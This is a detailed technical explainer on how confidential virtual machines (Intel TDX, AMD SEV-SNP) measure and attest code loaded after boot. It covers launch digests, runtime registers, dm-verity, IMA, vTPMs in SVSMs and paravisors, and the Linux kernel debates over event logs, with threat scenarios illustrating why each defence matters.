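# Runtime measurement of code loaded after boot in confidential virtual machines

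## What does a launch digest cover, and what runs afterwards?

In a confidential virtual machine (confidential VM), the hardware protects memory and processor state from the host computer. This lets people process sensitive material, such as health records or a proprietary AI model, on a cloud company's machines. In ordinary virtualization, the hypervisor, the host program that creates and schedules virtual machines, can read and change everything in a guest's memory. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) are processor technologies that prevent this. Both also let the guest prove to a remote party what software it started with, using the launch digest, a hash of the guest's initial memory that the hardware computes before the guest executes its first instruction. Most of what a server runs is loaded later, including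 services, libraries, scripts, containers and model weights. Runtime measurement records this later code in a form that a remote party can check.

### Whom a confidential VM distrusts

On Intel hardware, a software module sits between the host and the guest, isolates the guest's registers and encrypts its memory, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* page. On AMD hardware, a separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, generates an encryption key for each virtual machine and never gives it to the hypervisor.

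*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) places outside this boundary the hypervisor, the host operating system, the cloud's management and monitoring software, employees with root access to the host, other tenants, the network and the storage. Storage matters most for what follows, because the adversary controls the disk from which the guest loads its programs. Inside the boundary are the chip maker's silicon, keys and firmware, the cryptography, and the guest's own code. The design also assumes that whoever houses the machine will not physically attack the chip or the memory bus. Some of these assumptions have already failed. Using software alone, researchers extracted the root secret behind the signing keys of first-generation SEV-SNP chips, which is enough to forge the hardware's statements on affected chips. The design also does not guarantee availability, since the host can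 switch the guest off at any time.

Memory encryption is of little use to customers who cannot tell whether it is active or which program it protects. Remote attestation lets them check both. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the standard names for the roles involved. The attester, here the confidential VM, produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence, and the relying party uses the result to decide whether to hand over a secret or accept a connection. A reference value provider, usually the software's maker, supplies the hashes that the verifier should accept, and an endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence. In one of the document's examples, a manufacturer releases a machine-learning model, or the key to decrypt it, only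 to a device that has passed attestation. To prevent the replay of old evidence, the verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and checks that the signed reply contains it.

### Hashes, registers and quotes

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of code or data. With SHA-384, the function that TDX and SEV-SNP use, it is 48 bytes long whatever the size of the input, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. The hardware, or a component that plays its part, keeps measurements in registers that software cannot set to a value of its choice. Software can only extend them:

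new value = hash(old value ‖ new measurement)

The sign ‖ joins two strings end to end. A register that starts at zero holds hash(hash(0 ‖ *a*) ‖ *b*) after measurements *a* and *b*. Measuring *b* before *a* gives a different value. No further extension can restore an earlier value, because that would require finding an input that hashes to a chosen output. A program therefore cannot remove the trace of its own hash once it has gone into the register.

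Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* warns that a software update, or even a change in loading order, produces a completely different register value, so a policy that requires exact values breaks often. The guest therefore also keeps an event log, an ordered list of the measurements, which a verifier can use to recompute the register value and then assess each entry.

The values must be signed before a remote verifier can rely on them. On SEV-SNP, the Secure Processor signs an attestation report of about one kilobyte that contains the launch digest. TDX takes two steps (Intel, 2025). The TDX module first produces a report authenticated with a key that only the processor can use, so only software on the same machine can check it. A quoting enclave, which is a separate protected program, then checks the report and signs its contents with a key whose certificate leads back to Intel.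 The signed result, called a quote, contains the register values and one field that the caller fills in.

That field, the report data, is 64 bytes long. The guest can put the verifier's nonce there and can add the hash of the public key for an encrypted connection, which shows the verifier that the connection ends inside the attested machine and not at a relay. For longer statements, the guest puts the hash of a document in the field. According to AMD's firmware specification, the firmware does not interpret these bytes. The signature therefore proves only that software in the guest supplied them. Asad and colleagues point out that an attacker who breaks into the guest before it requests a report can get a signed report containing the hash of the attacker's own key.

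The hypervisor fills a host-set configuration field at launch, and the field then stays fixed and appears in every report. AMD's version, HOST_DATA, has 32 bytes. Intel's version, MRCONFIGID, has 48, and the Linux kernel documentation describes it as immutable storage for an identifier of the guest's configuration. The host is untrusted, but the field is still useful because a false entry is visible. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes the usual pattern: the host stores a policy's hash in the field, software inside the guest accepts a policy only if its hash matches, and the verifier compares the field with the hash it expects. If the host substitutes a laxer policy, it must either write that policy's hash, which the verifier rejects, or leave the expected hash in place, in which case the guest rejects the policy.

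### What goes into the launch digest

On SEV-SNP, the Secure Processor updates the digest page by page as the hypervisor builds the guest. For each page, it hashes a record containing the digest so far, the hash of the page's contents, its address in the guest, its type and its access permissions. Loading the same code at a different address or in a different order therefore changes the result. Changing the number of virtual processors does too, because the initial state of each one is added to the digest separately. The digest leaves out some contents, such as the guest's secret communication keys, which are new at each launch and would otherwise change the digest every time. The page that holds these keys contributes only its address and type.

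Intel's counterpart is a register named MRTD. When the host adds a page, the TDX module adds the page's address to the hash, and a separate command adds the contents in chunks of 256 bytes. Intel's specification allows the loader to skip the second command for a page that the guest's own code will wipe and initialize, so an MRTD value identifies only the measured contents, and anyone relying on it must trust the measured code to handle the other pages properly. A last command finalizes the register, after which the host can't add more pages this way.

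How much software the launch digest identifies depends on how the machine boots. On Google Cloud, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*, the software in the launch digest is the virtual firmware, on both TDX and SEV-SNP. The firmware runs first, then finds and starts everything else. Google publishes signed statements of the digests it considers genuine, so the reference values come from the company that runs the host. A customer who relies on these statements learns that the firmware is Google's, but must still trust Google to have written it well.

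The digest covers more with direct boot, in which the host passes the operating-system kernel to the firmware at launch, together with the initial RAM disk, a small temporary file system that the kernel uses to get started. According to Asad and colleagues, the SEV-SNP digest then covers the firmware, kernel, initial RAM disk, kernel command line and initial processor state. A customer can compute the expected value beforehand with an open-source tool, provided that every component builds to exactly the same bytes each time. Even a timestamp inside one binary can cause a mismatch. The digest still does not cover file systems mounted from disk or code from the network.

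### How measured boot extends the chain

When the launch digest covers only the firmware, measured boot can record the software that loads next. Each stage hashes the next one and extends a register with the result before handing over control. The firmware measures the bootloader. The bootloader, typically GRUB on Linux, measures its own commands, the kernel's command line and the files it reads, including the kernel and the initial RAM disk. Birkholz and colleagues stress that the bootloader must not be able to alter what the firmware recorded about it. Extend-only registers meet this requirement as long as the bootloader cannot write to them directly.

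These measurements should also be out of the host's reach, but they aren't always. TDX stores them in runtime registers inside the TDX module. SEV-SNP has no such registers, so Google Cloud stores the boot record of an SEV-SNP machine in a virtual TPM (software that imitates a TPM security chip), which the host's hypervisor controls. For that reason, Google calls these measurements "software attested". A customer who wanted to avoid trusting the host therefore still has to trust it for the measurements of everything after the firmware.

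The chain ordinarily ends when the kernel starts. The kernel could measure applications in the same way, but Linux does so only if someone configures it to.

### An inference server from power-on to first answer

For example, a TDX machine that serves a language model might boot from a cloud disk through GRUB, start its services, load a Python runtime, pull a container from a registry, read the model's weights and finally compile kernels for the processor or the GPU. These kernels are small computing routines, unrelated to the operating-system kernel.

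| Step, in order of time | Launch digest | Measured boot | What neither shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host places the firmware in memory and starts the machine | The firmware image | The firmware's configuration, including Secure Boot settings | Whether the firmware has flaws |
| GRUB loads the kernel | Nothing more | Bootloader, kernel, command line, initial RAM disk | What the kernel will load next |
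| The kernel mounts the main disk and starts services | Nothing more | Nothing more | Service programs, shared libraries, settings on the disk |
| A service loads the Python runtime | Nothing more | Nothing more | The interpreter, its compiled modules, the scripts |
| The container engine pulls an image | Nothing more | Nothing more | Which image the registry delivered |
| The server reads the weights | Nothing more | Nothing more | Which model this is |
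| A compiler produces computing kernels | Nothing more | Nothing more | Machine code that did not exist at boot |

With direct boot, the launch digest would also cover the kernel, the command line and the initial RAM disk. The last five rows would not change.

Those rows leave room for a simple attack. Suppose nothing else protects the contents of the main disk, and the host alters one shared library on it before starting the machine. The firmware, bootloader, kernel, command line and initial RAM disk are all genuine, so the registers hold the values that the verifier expects. Every cryptographic check succeeds, but none of them covers the altered library. The relying party then sends the key that decrypts the model's weights. The library runs inside the protected memory with the server's own privileges, so it can read the weights and pass them on.

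### Recording each load, or committing in advance

One remedy is to keep measuring after boot by hashing each item as it loads. In Linux, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes a file on access, records its path and hash in a list, and extends a register with the entry. The verifier receives the list and can judge each entry. Imamura notes that a policy can accept a range of versions, or reject library versions with known severe vulnerabilities, instead of requiring one exact hash per file. The approach suits machines whose software changes while they run, but somebody has to supply reference values for everything on the list, and an altered library appears there only after it has loaded.

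The other remedy is to fix at boot everything that the machine may load, so that one measurement covers it all. dm-verity, a Linux mechanism for read-only disks, does this with a tree of hashes. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page gives an example with 32,768 disk blocks of 4,096 bytes, or 128 MiB. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so one block holds 128 of them. A tool hashes all the data blocks and packs the results into 256 hash blocks. It then hashes those blocks and packs the results into two more, whose hashes go into one root block. The root hash is the hash of the root block together with a random string called a salt, and it depends on every byte of the disk.

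When a program reads a block, the kernel hashes it and compares the result with the entry in the tree. It then checks the hash block that contains the entry against the level above, and continues up to the root. If any comparison fails, the read fails. This takes four hash computations in the example, and fewer once the kernel has checked the upper levels. The number of computations rises slowly with the amount of data, since a tree of the same height could cover 8 GiB.

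Nothing in the hash tree protects the root hash, so it must come from a trusted source, such as the kernel command line. Measured boot records the command line, and with direct boot the launch digest covers it. If the host alters a library but leaves the tree alone, the kernel's read of the changed block fails. If the host also rebuilds the tree, the root hash changes, so the host has to change the command line to match, and the measurement won't match the value the verifier expects.

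The dm-verity settings need checking along with the root hash. With `ignore_corruption`, the kernel logs a bad block but lets the read proceed. With `check_at_most_once`, it saves work by verifying each data block only on the first read. This catches tampering done while the disk was offline but misses later tampering. That may be acceptable for a laptop, but it is a poor choice for a confidential VM, whose disk is always under the adversary's control.

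In the inference server, dm-verity can cover the services and the Python runtime. It can also cover the container image and the weights if the builder puts them on a protected disk beforehand. It cannot cover an image that an operator chooses later, and every software update requires a new root hash, a new reference value and usually a restart. A field set by the host can instead commit to a policy that lists acceptable container images, which is looser than committing to the bytes of a disk. Neither method works well for compute kernels compiled at runtime, because no file exists to hash in advance and the compiler may never write one.

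### Measurement, enforcement and correctness

Measurement alone does not stop a malicious program from running. It only adds the program's hash to a register, as it would for any other program. The record can give the relying party a reason to withhold further secrets, but that does not help if the model weights have already left the machine.

Enforcement means refusing to run or load anything that hasn't been approved. dm-verity does this when it makes a read fail. SEV-SNP can also enforce at launch. The guest's owner signs the expected digest in advance, and the Secure Processor refuses to start the machine if the actual digest differs. Asad and colleagues observe that without this check, a modified guest has already run by the time a verifier notices. But a remote verifier can rely on enforcement inside the guest only if measurements show that the kernel is the expected one and that it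 is set to block unapproved content rather than just log it.

A hash identifies a program but carries no information about its quality. If the approved image contains a backdoor, attestation will still confirm that this exact image is running. The hash doesn't reveal unintentional flaws either. An attacker who exploits a memory error in the kernel after boot can do so without loading any new file, and the launch digest does not change.

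Evidence about flaws has to come from examining the code. If the source is public and builds reproducibly, anyone can inspect it and compute the reference value. For proprietary software, Imamura proposes running the audits inside attested hardware. One signed report then ties the audit's verdict to the hash of the source code, and a second ties that source to the finished program. The prototype ran a security scanner on a Python script inside an Intel enclave. Imamura cautions that a clean result from fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs, means only that no failure turned up in that run. A developer can also commission many audits and publish only the favorable ones, so Imamura proposes that relying parties prescribe the audits they require.

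## How do TDX runtime registers work?

Measured boot on a TDX machine ends when the kernel starts, but the registers that hold its results can be extended for as long as the machine runs. Intel calls them runtime measurement registers (RTMRs). Each trust domain, Intel's name for a confidential VM, has four, numbered 0 to 3, and each holds one 48-byte SHA-384 value. The TDX module copies all four into every report, along with MRTD. If a program extends a register, even weeks after boot, that register's value will be different in every later quote.

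### What each register holds

The TDX module handles all four registers the same way. Their separate uses come from the TPM, a security chip with its own extend-only registers, called platform configuration registers (PCRs). Boot software written for TPMs already had a PCR for each kind of event, so the UEFI specification, the standard for PC firmware, maps groups of PCRs to the TDX registers. The middle column below follows Xu's *OvmfPkg/TdTcg2Dxe*, a correction to the open-source firmware that many virtual machines use. The right-hand column shows the assignment that Google Cloud publishes for its TDX machines.

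| TDX register | PCRs that map to it | Contents on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | 0 | Virtual firmware |
| RTMR 0 | 1 and 7 | Firmware configuration: hand-off block, ACPI tables, Secure Boot settings |
| RTMR 1 | 2 to 6 | Bootloader (shim and GRUB) |
| RTMR 2 | 8 to 15 | Kernel and its command line |
| RTMR 3 | None | Measurements from the user's own programs |

The hand-off block describes the guest's memory, and the ACPI tables describe its virtual hardware. The host supplies both, so it can change RTMR 0 by supplying different ones, but it can't stop genuine firmware from recording the difference. Shim is a small signed program that starts GRUB. The mapping assigns no PCR to RTMR 3, so boot software leaves that register at zero, and the guest's owner can decide what goes into it.

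TDX fits fifteen PCRs into three registers, so it combines measurements that a TPM keeps separate. On a TPM, PCR 7 holds only the Secure Boot policy, and Google Cloud notes that two different images signed under the same keys give the same PCR 7. On TDX, RTMR 0 holds both that policy and the description of the virtual hardware, so it can change when the policy hasn't. A verifier who cares only about Secure Boot has to find the right entry in the event log.

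The assignment is also only a convention. Yao and Lu's *Secure Bootloader for Confidential Computing* describes TD-shim, a lightweight firmware that starts a kernel directly, without GRUB. The paper's diagram of TD-shim's measurements includes MRTD, RTMR 0 and RTMR 1, but not RTMR 2. A verifier therefore needs to know which boot software a VM used before it can tell what each register in the quote records.

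Shim and GRUB call a measurement service in the firmware, which extends the register and adds an entry to the event log. The firmware code, which Debian distributes as *Rtmr.c*, makes the same call to the TDX module that the kernel makes later. The UEFI mapping assigns index 0 to MRTD and index 1 to RTMR 0, whereas the TDX module assigns index 0 to RTMR 0.

### From a program to the TDX module

Since version 6.16, Linux has exposed the registers as files in `/sys/devices/virtual/misc/tdx_guest/measurements`. Reading `rtmr3:sha384` returns the register's value, and writing 48 bytes to it extends the register, according to the Linux kernel documentation (2025). The same directory has read-only files for MRTD and for the fields fixed at launch, including MRCONFIGID. A program in the guest can therefore check a policy file against the hash the host committed to without first requesting a quote.

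Xing, in *[PATCH v3 0/5] tsm-mr*, the April 2025 version of the code, describes a typical use in which a program extends an RTMR with the measurement of a container image before running the image. The program hashes the image with SHA-384 and writes the 48 raw bytes of the hash to the file for RTMR 3. The kernel and the TDX module receive only the hash, not the image.

A write to a runtime register's file first reaches Intel's *tsm-mr.c* (2024), code that Linux shares between processor makers. This code rejects the write unless it starts at the beginning of the file and is exactly 48 bytes, the register's length. It then calls the TDX driver, Intel's *TDX guest user interface driver* (2022), which takes a lock so that no other extend or report can run through the driver at the same time. The driver copies the 48 bytes into a buffer aligned to 64 bytes. The kernel then executes TDCALL, the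 instruction with which a guest requests a service from the TDX module, and passes the buffer's address and the register's number.

The module then extends RTMR 3 with the 48 bytes. In the draft specification that Intel (2026) published in April, the buffer must be in the guest's private memory, so the host cannot replace the measurement before it reaches the module. The module also needs exclusive access to the registers during an extend. If another operation is using them, the module returns a "busy" status and the caller can try again.

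After a successful write, the kernel marks its stored copies of the registers as out of date. On the next read, the driver fetches a new report from the TDX module and takes the values from it. These values are unsigned, so a program that needs evidence for a remote party must still request a quote through a separate interface, available in Linux since version 6.7.

### Who may write, and what a false entry can do

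Any process in the guest may read the files, but only the root user may write to them. Root can write to all four, so a careless administrator can spoil the boot record, although nobody can forge one this way. The kernel documentation lists all four as writable, and the driver does not exclude any of them. However, a comment in *[PATCH v3 3/5] x86/tdx* (2025) describes the kernel function as a way for users to extend registers with an index above 1, which would leave out RTMR 0 and RTMR 1.

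Suppose a verifier expects RTMR 3 to contain a single entry, the hash of an approved container image. An attacker who becomes root after an honest program has recorded that image can add entries but cannot remove the first. If the attacker adds any, the register no longer matches and the verifier withholds its keys. This is only a denial of service, which the host can cause anyway.

An attacker who becomes root before the first extend can extend the register with the approved image's hash and then start something else. The register then holds the value that the verifier expects. An extend-only register protects entries made before a break-in, but the attacker can choose every later entry. Some systems therefore add a final entry to RTMR 3 once the approved containers have started, so that the verifier can detect any later extend.

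Even without an attacker, the value of RTMR 3 proves only that privileged software in the guest extended the register with certain bytes in a certain order. Those bytes need not be the hash of any file, and the software may have hashed one file and run another. If a program starts without an extend, the register does not record it.

The verifier can trust an entry only if it can identify the software that made it. Suppose a small agent in the initial RAM disk hashes each image and then starts it. Measured boot records the RAM disk in RTMR 2, so the verifier can tell which agent is running, and someone can read its source code to check that it starts the same bytes it hashed. If the agent is on the main disk instead, that disk needs dm-verity. Otherwise the host may have replaced the agent before boot, so the verifier can't trust its entries.

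### No reset, and one free register for everyone

Intel's draft defines a call for the guest to extend an RTMR but none to reset it. A measured container therefore still affects the register's value after it stops, and an agent that measures at every start extends the register again when the container restarts. Only a new trust domain starts with the register at zero. This suits a machine that runs one container and then shuts down, because the register has one predictable value. On a server that runs for months, the value depends on every extension since the trust domain started, and interpreting it requires a log.

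Two features in Intel's draft, both labeled "unreleased", would make stray entries more harmful. The first, sealing, lets a guest request a lasting encryption key that depends on its measurements. If that key depends on RTMR 3, one unexpected extend could leave the guest unable to recover the key to its data. The second lets the guest present a signed list of reference measurements, which the TDX module compares with the current values before it assigns the guest a security version number. The module returns an error if they differ.

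The conventional assignment leaves a single register for all software that runs after boot. A container agent, an application and perhaps IMA may all add measurements to it, which form one chain in the order they arrive. If ten containers start in an unpredictable order, there are 3,628,800 possible orders, each with a different final value, so a verifier who has only the register cannot practically list the acceptable values.

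A log lets the verifier follow the actual order of the extends, provided the log and the register agree. They can disagree even when every program is honest. This happens if program A adds its entry to the log, program B adds its own and extends the register, and then A extends the register. The log lists A before B, but the register was extended with B before A, so replay fails. The kernel's lock serializes the extends, but it does not cover a log that programs keep in their own file.

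### Why Linux got the registers without a log

Kernel developers argued about this problem for more than a year. Ortiz (2024), in *[RFC PATCH v2 0/4] tsm* proposed a common Linux interface for extending and reading such registers in January 2024, but had not yet implemented the event log. James Bottomley replied that the interface was unusable without one. He wanted programs to pass each log entry to the kernel, which would record it and extend the register in one step to keep the log and register consistent. He added that programs would have to share registers because there are too few to give each process its own.

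Cedric Xing of Intel preferred to leave the log to ordinary programs, which could lock the log file while they extended the register. A malicious process might hold the lock forever or corrupt the log, but Xing thought this hardly mattered, because a machine running such a process was already untrustworthy and a sensible relying party would reject it. His reasoning applies to sabotage, but not to an intruder who keeps the log intact to pass the check. Dan Williams, who later submitted the code for inclusion in Linux, sided with Bottomley and saw no need for the kernel to leave "deliberately pointy edges" for programs.

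People with products to ship were impatient for the patches. In August 2024 Qinkun Bao, whose product already kept a log in a standard format, wrote that without them "RTMR3 is completely unused", and that the developers should not hold them up for months over a problem that TPMs had not solved either. In the discussion of a redesign, *[PATCH RFC 0/3] tsm* (2024), Jean-Philippe Brucker sketched a directory for each register, with one file to add an event and another to read the log. The next year's version, by Xing (2025), in *[PATCH 0/4] tsm*, had no log for these extends, and a reviewer asked why not and what problems this would cause.

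Linux adopted the simple version, which Williams (2025), in *[GIT PULL] Trusted Security Manager (TSM) updates for 6.16* submitted on 29 May 2025. The shared code was 251 lines long then and the same length in Linux 6.19. It keeps no event log, and its tracing hooks, which fire on each write, are a debugging aid. Whoever extends RTMR 3 through the files has to keep the log separately and get it to the verifier.

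### Arm, RISC-V and AMD

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) and RISC-V's CoVE have similar measurement registers. According to Ortiz, both let a guest extend and read the registers, and both include the values in signed reports. On Arm, a protected guest has one fixed initial measurement and four Realm Extensible Measurements, numbered 0 to 3. These use SHA-256 or SHA-512, depending on the guest's configuration.

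In April 2026, Mujawar, in *[PATCH 0/3] arm64/virt* proposed adding the Arm registers to Linux as files, like those for TDX. This reopened the old argument. Jason Gunthorpe said that extending registers without logging was "too low level" to build an attestation system on, and asked for one common interface that would extend measurements, update and report their logs, and supply signed values on any platform. Suzuki Poulose of Arm agreed that such a subsystem would help, and thought the raw registers might eventually need to connect to IMA. When Mujawar explained how the firmware would pass its log to the operating system, Gunthorpe (2026) replied that the question had been about access from ordinary Linux programs. The host side is also unfinished. In July 2026, developers were still reviewing version 15 of the code that lets Linux's own hypervisor run Arm confidential virtual machines,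 *[PATCH v15 00/37] arm64*.

SEV-SNP has nothing comparable to TDX's runtime registers. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* describes report fields including the launch digest and HOST_DATA, both fixed at launch. Contrast, the company's software for confidential containers, puts a policy's hash in HOST_DATA. This commits the guest to the policy in advance but does not record anything that happens after launch.

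An SEV-SNP guest could put the hash of a newly loaded program in the report data. But whoever requests a report chooses all 64 bytes of that data each time, so an intruder can leave out a hash that an honest program reported earlier, and the new report will still have a valid signature. On TDX, the earlier hash would still be part of the register's value. To get the same protection, an SEV-SNP guest needs software that behaves like an extend-only register and runs where neither the host nor an intruder in the guest's operating system can rewrite its memory.

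## Where can a virtual TPM run out of the host's reach?

A virtual TPM (vTPM) can supply the runtime registers that SEV-SNP lacks, if it is out of the host's reach. On both AMD and Intel processors, a vTPM can run inside the confidential VM, in a small program with more privilege than the operating system.

### What Linux tools expect from a TPM

A TPM has 24 PCRs, numbered 0 to 23, and can keep several banks of them, each using a different hash function. It signs quotes with an attestation key that never leaves the chip. A quote covers only the PCRs that the verifier asks for. A separate endorsement key identifies the TPM. If the TPM is a physical chip, its manufacturer signs a certificate for that key.

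A TPM can also seal a secret, which means encrypting it so that the TPM decrypts it only while chosen PCRs hold chosen values. For example, a Linux machine's owner can seal the disk key to the PCR values of a normal boot. The disk then unlocks without a password on a normal boot, but stays locked if someone starts a different kernel, because the PCR values differ.

A lot of Linux software depends on these functions. IMA extends a PCR as files load, and Keylime, an open-source attestation system, collects quotes and logs from fleets of machines. A vTPM that accepts the standard commands lets such tools work with few or no changes.

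Cloud companies often run the vTPM on the host, as Google Cloud does with its Shielded VM vTPM. The host obtains a certificate for this vTPM's attestation key from Google's certificate authority. A valid signature therefore shows that the quote came from Google's vTPM, but not that the PCR values in it are correct. An attacker who controls the host can write the approved values into the PCRs and have the vTPM sign them. Google still provides this vTPM on its TDX machines for software that expects one, and anyone who uses such software has to trust the host again.

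Ruocco, an IBM researcher, puts the vTPM inside the confidential VM at a higher privilege level than the customer's software, and rules out running it in either the host or the guest's operating system.

### An SVSM at the highest privilege level

SEV-SNP divides a guest into four virtual machine privilege levels (VMPLs), numbered 0 to 3. Software at VMPL0, the most privileged level, controls which memory the lower levels can use. Normally the whole operating system runs at VMPL0. If the guest has a Secure VM Service Module (SVSM), that small program runs at VMPL0 instead, and the operating system runs at a lower level and calls the SVSM for a few privileged operations. AMD published a specification for these calls.

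*Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (Narayanan, Almási and colleagues, 2023) puts a vTPM inside an SVSM. The host loads the SVSM and the virtual firmware, and the Secure Processor includes both in the launch digest. The SVSM runs first, creates the vTPM and then starts the firmware at VMPL1.

To extend a PCR, the guest's kernel writes a TPM command to a page of its encrypted memory and exits to the hypervisor. The hypervisor resumes the virtual processor at VMPL0, where the vTPM reads the command, updates the register and writes its reply to the same page. The hypervisor then returns the processor to VMPL1. It cannot read or change the page, and it can refuse to make a switch only by halting the whole machine.

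Earlier designs ran the vTPM in a separate protected environment. SvTPM runs each vTPM in an Intel enclave, and CoCoTPM uses one confidential VM to serve many others. Both need an encrypted, mutually authenticated connection between the guest and its vTPM. An SVSM needs no such connection because vTPM commands never leave the guest's memory. It also gives each VM a private vTPM, whereas compromising a shared vTPM manager would endanger every VM it serves.

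The vTPM is now part of COCONUT-SVSM (Rödel and Hopkins, 2024), an open-source SVSM to which engineers at IBM, Red Hat and Intel contribute. Customers can read the code and build it themselves. The build produces an IGVM file, which holds everything a host needs to launch the machine. According to QEMU's *Independent Guest Virtual Machine (IGVM) support*, the builder can calculate the launch digest from this file in advance. The customer can then use that digest as a reference value if the cloud company agrees to launch the customer's file.

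The reference value has to come from the build, not from the running machine. Under the test instructions in COCONUT-SVSM's *Attestation*, a user whose measurements don't match copies the value from the report and restarts the server with it. That works for a demonstration, but a real verifier that did the same would accept any SVSM the host loaded.

### Microsoft's paravisor

A paravisor has the same privileged position as an SVSM but does more for the guest. On Microsoft's hypervisor, Hyper-V, it runs at VMPL0 and the guest's operating system runs at VMPL2, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Confidential Computing VMs*. The paravisor sets up the encrypted memory, emulates devices including the TPM, and blocks interrupts that a malicious host sends when the processor's rules forbid them.

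*OpenHCL*, a 2024 presentation by Microsoft engineer Oo, explains that the company wanted more than an SVSM because Windows and older versions of Linux can't handle every aspect of running in a confidential VM. The paravisor handles the rest for them. No standard defines how the guest and the paravisor divide this work. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a guest cannot query a paravisor for the functions it provides, so kernel developers have to hard-code that information in the guest.

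OpenHCL, Microsoft's paravisor, consists of a specialized Linux kernel and several programs written in Rust. The vTPM can run in a separate process as an extra layer of protection, according to the OpenHCL architecture guide. Phoronix's *Microsoft Open-Sources Rust-Written OpenHCL For Running Confidential Intel/AMD VMs* reports that Microsoft released the source code in October 2024, when Azure was already using the software. The security company Quarkslab notes that anyone can build an OpenHCL image from that source or download a finished one.

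However, Azure's customers run the build that Microsoft supplies, and they need reproducible builds to match it to the public source. After OpenHCL's release, the documentation of Constellation, Edgeless Systems' software for clusters of confidential VMs, still described reproducible builds as not yet available and classified Azure's firmware as closed-source code that the customer has to trust.

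This matters because a paravisor can read the guest's memory. As with Google's firmware, the company that operates the host also wrote the paravisor, and a customer who cannot rebuild it must rely on Microsoft's description of what it does.

### TDX partitioning

On Intel processors, TDX partitioning supports a similar layer. A trust domain can contain up to four virtual machines, according to Intel's TD partitioning specification (2026). One of them, called L1, manages the others, called L2. The SVSM or paravisor runs in L1, and the customer's operating system runs in an L2 machine.

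L1 can read, write and execute every private page in the trust domain. It controls which pages each L2 machine can access and with what permissions, so it can keep the operating system out of the vTPM's memory. When an L2 machine exits, the TDX module handles the exit first and passes most exits to L1 without involving the host.

TDX does not measure the L2 machines separately; Intel leaves that to L1. In *Intel TD Partitioning and vTPM on COCONUT-SVSM* (Fang, Dong and Yao, 2024), three Intel engineers describe how they divide the measurements. MRTD covers COCONUT-SVSM, including its vTPM. COCONUT-SVSM then measures the L2 machine's firmware into PCR 0 before starting it. The firmware extends PCRs 1 to 7 with its own data, and the operating system uses PCRs 8 and up.

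The demonstration booted an ordinary Linux kernel in L2, but in 2024 only part of the TDX code had been merged into the main COCONUT-SVSM project. Azure uses partitioning for its TDX machines and runs the paravisor in L1.

| Arrangement | Who writes the privileged layer | Can the customer inspect or rebuild it? | What the launch digest covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCONUT-SVSM on SEV-SNP | An open-source project | Yes, both | SVSM, vTPM and virtual firmware, plus the kernel with direct boot |
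| Paravisor on Azure | Microsoft | OpenHCL's source is public, but Constellation was still waiting for reproducible Azure builds | Paravisor, vTPM and virtual firmware |
| COCONUT-SVSM on TDX | The same open-source project, with code from Intel | Yes, both | SVSM and vTPM, while PCR 0 covers the firmware |

### Tying the vTPM's key to the hardware report

A newly made vTPM has no manufacturer to certify its key, so a verifier has no reason to believe its quotes. The hardware report takes the certificate's place, as in the design by Narayanan and colleagues.

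1. The vTPM makes an endorsement key pair from random seeds that the processor supplies.
2. It puts the hash of the public key in the report data and asks the Secure Processor for a report. Each VMPL has its own key for talking to the Secure Processor, so software at a lower level cannot pretend that its request came from VMPL0.
3. The vTPM stores the signed report where a physical TPM would keep the manufacturer's certificate. The guest sends it to the verifier along with the public endorsement key.
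4. The verifier checks AMD's signature, compares the launch digest with the reference value for an approved SVSM, and checks that the request came from VMPL0. It also hashes the endorsement key and compares the result with the report data.
5. The verifier encrypts a secret in such a way that only a TPM holding both this endorsement key and a particular attestation key can recover it. The right answer shows that the two keys belong to the same vTPM.
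6. The verifier sends a nonce and receives a quote signed with that attestation key. It can now believe the PCR values and check the event log against them.

Only step 4 differs much from the procedure for a physical TPM. To get Keylime to accept their vTPM, the researchers changed little more than Keylime's check of the endorsement key's certificate.

Suppose a verifier checks the hardware report and the TPM quote separately, without checking the link between them. An intruder with root access on the inference server has replaced a library with one that steals the model's weights. The intruder starts a second vTPM as an ordinary program, extends it with the hashes of the approved files and sends its quote. The hardware report is genuine, the quote has a valid signature, and the log matches the PCRs. The verifier therefore releases the key to the weights, even though the PCR values came from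 a program the intruder controls.

Comparing the key hash with the report data stops this, unless the intruder can get a new report for the fake vTPM's key. An operating system at VMPL1 can request one, and AMD's signature on it will be genuine, but the report will show VMPL1. The host could get around that check by starting the machine without an SVSM, so that the operating system runs at VMPL0, but the launch digest would then be wrong. A report copied from another machine or an earlier boot fails because it contains the hash of a different endorsement key.

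The scheme also depends on unpredictable random numbers, because an attacker who could guess the seeds could recreate the vTPM's private keys and forge its quotes. The guest gets the seeds directly from the processor, out of the host's control, but some AMD processors once had a fault that made the random-number instruction return a constant. Narayanan and colleagues suggest mixing in a second source of randomness, such as a hash of a key derived by the Secure Processor.

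On Azure, the paravisor makes the link by writing a short document that contains the vTPM's public endorsement and attestation keys and some of the machine's settings, then putting the document's hash in the report data, according to Microsoft. The guest can add 64 bytes of its own to the document but cannot remove the keys. *Crate az_snp_vtpm* on docs.rs describes a library that compares the document's hash with the one in the report. On TDX, the verifier must also check that the attestation key in the document signed the TPM quote, according to *Crate az_tdx_vtpm* on docs.rs.

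Azure's SEV-SNP machines generate the hardware report at boot and keep it in the vTPM, so it cannot contain a nonce the verifier chooses later. The nonce goes in the TPM quote instead. Azure also issues its own certificate for the attestation key. A verifier that checks only this certificate gets no benefit from the processor's signature and is trusting Microsoft, as it would with a vTPM on the host.

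Customers also don't have to use Microsoft's verification service. According to Microsoft's *Leverage virtual TPMs in Azure confidential VMs*, they can check the raw AMD report themselves. A 2025 Intel tutorial shows how Intel's own service checks vTPM evidence from Azure's TDX machines, including boot measurements and IMA's file measurements.

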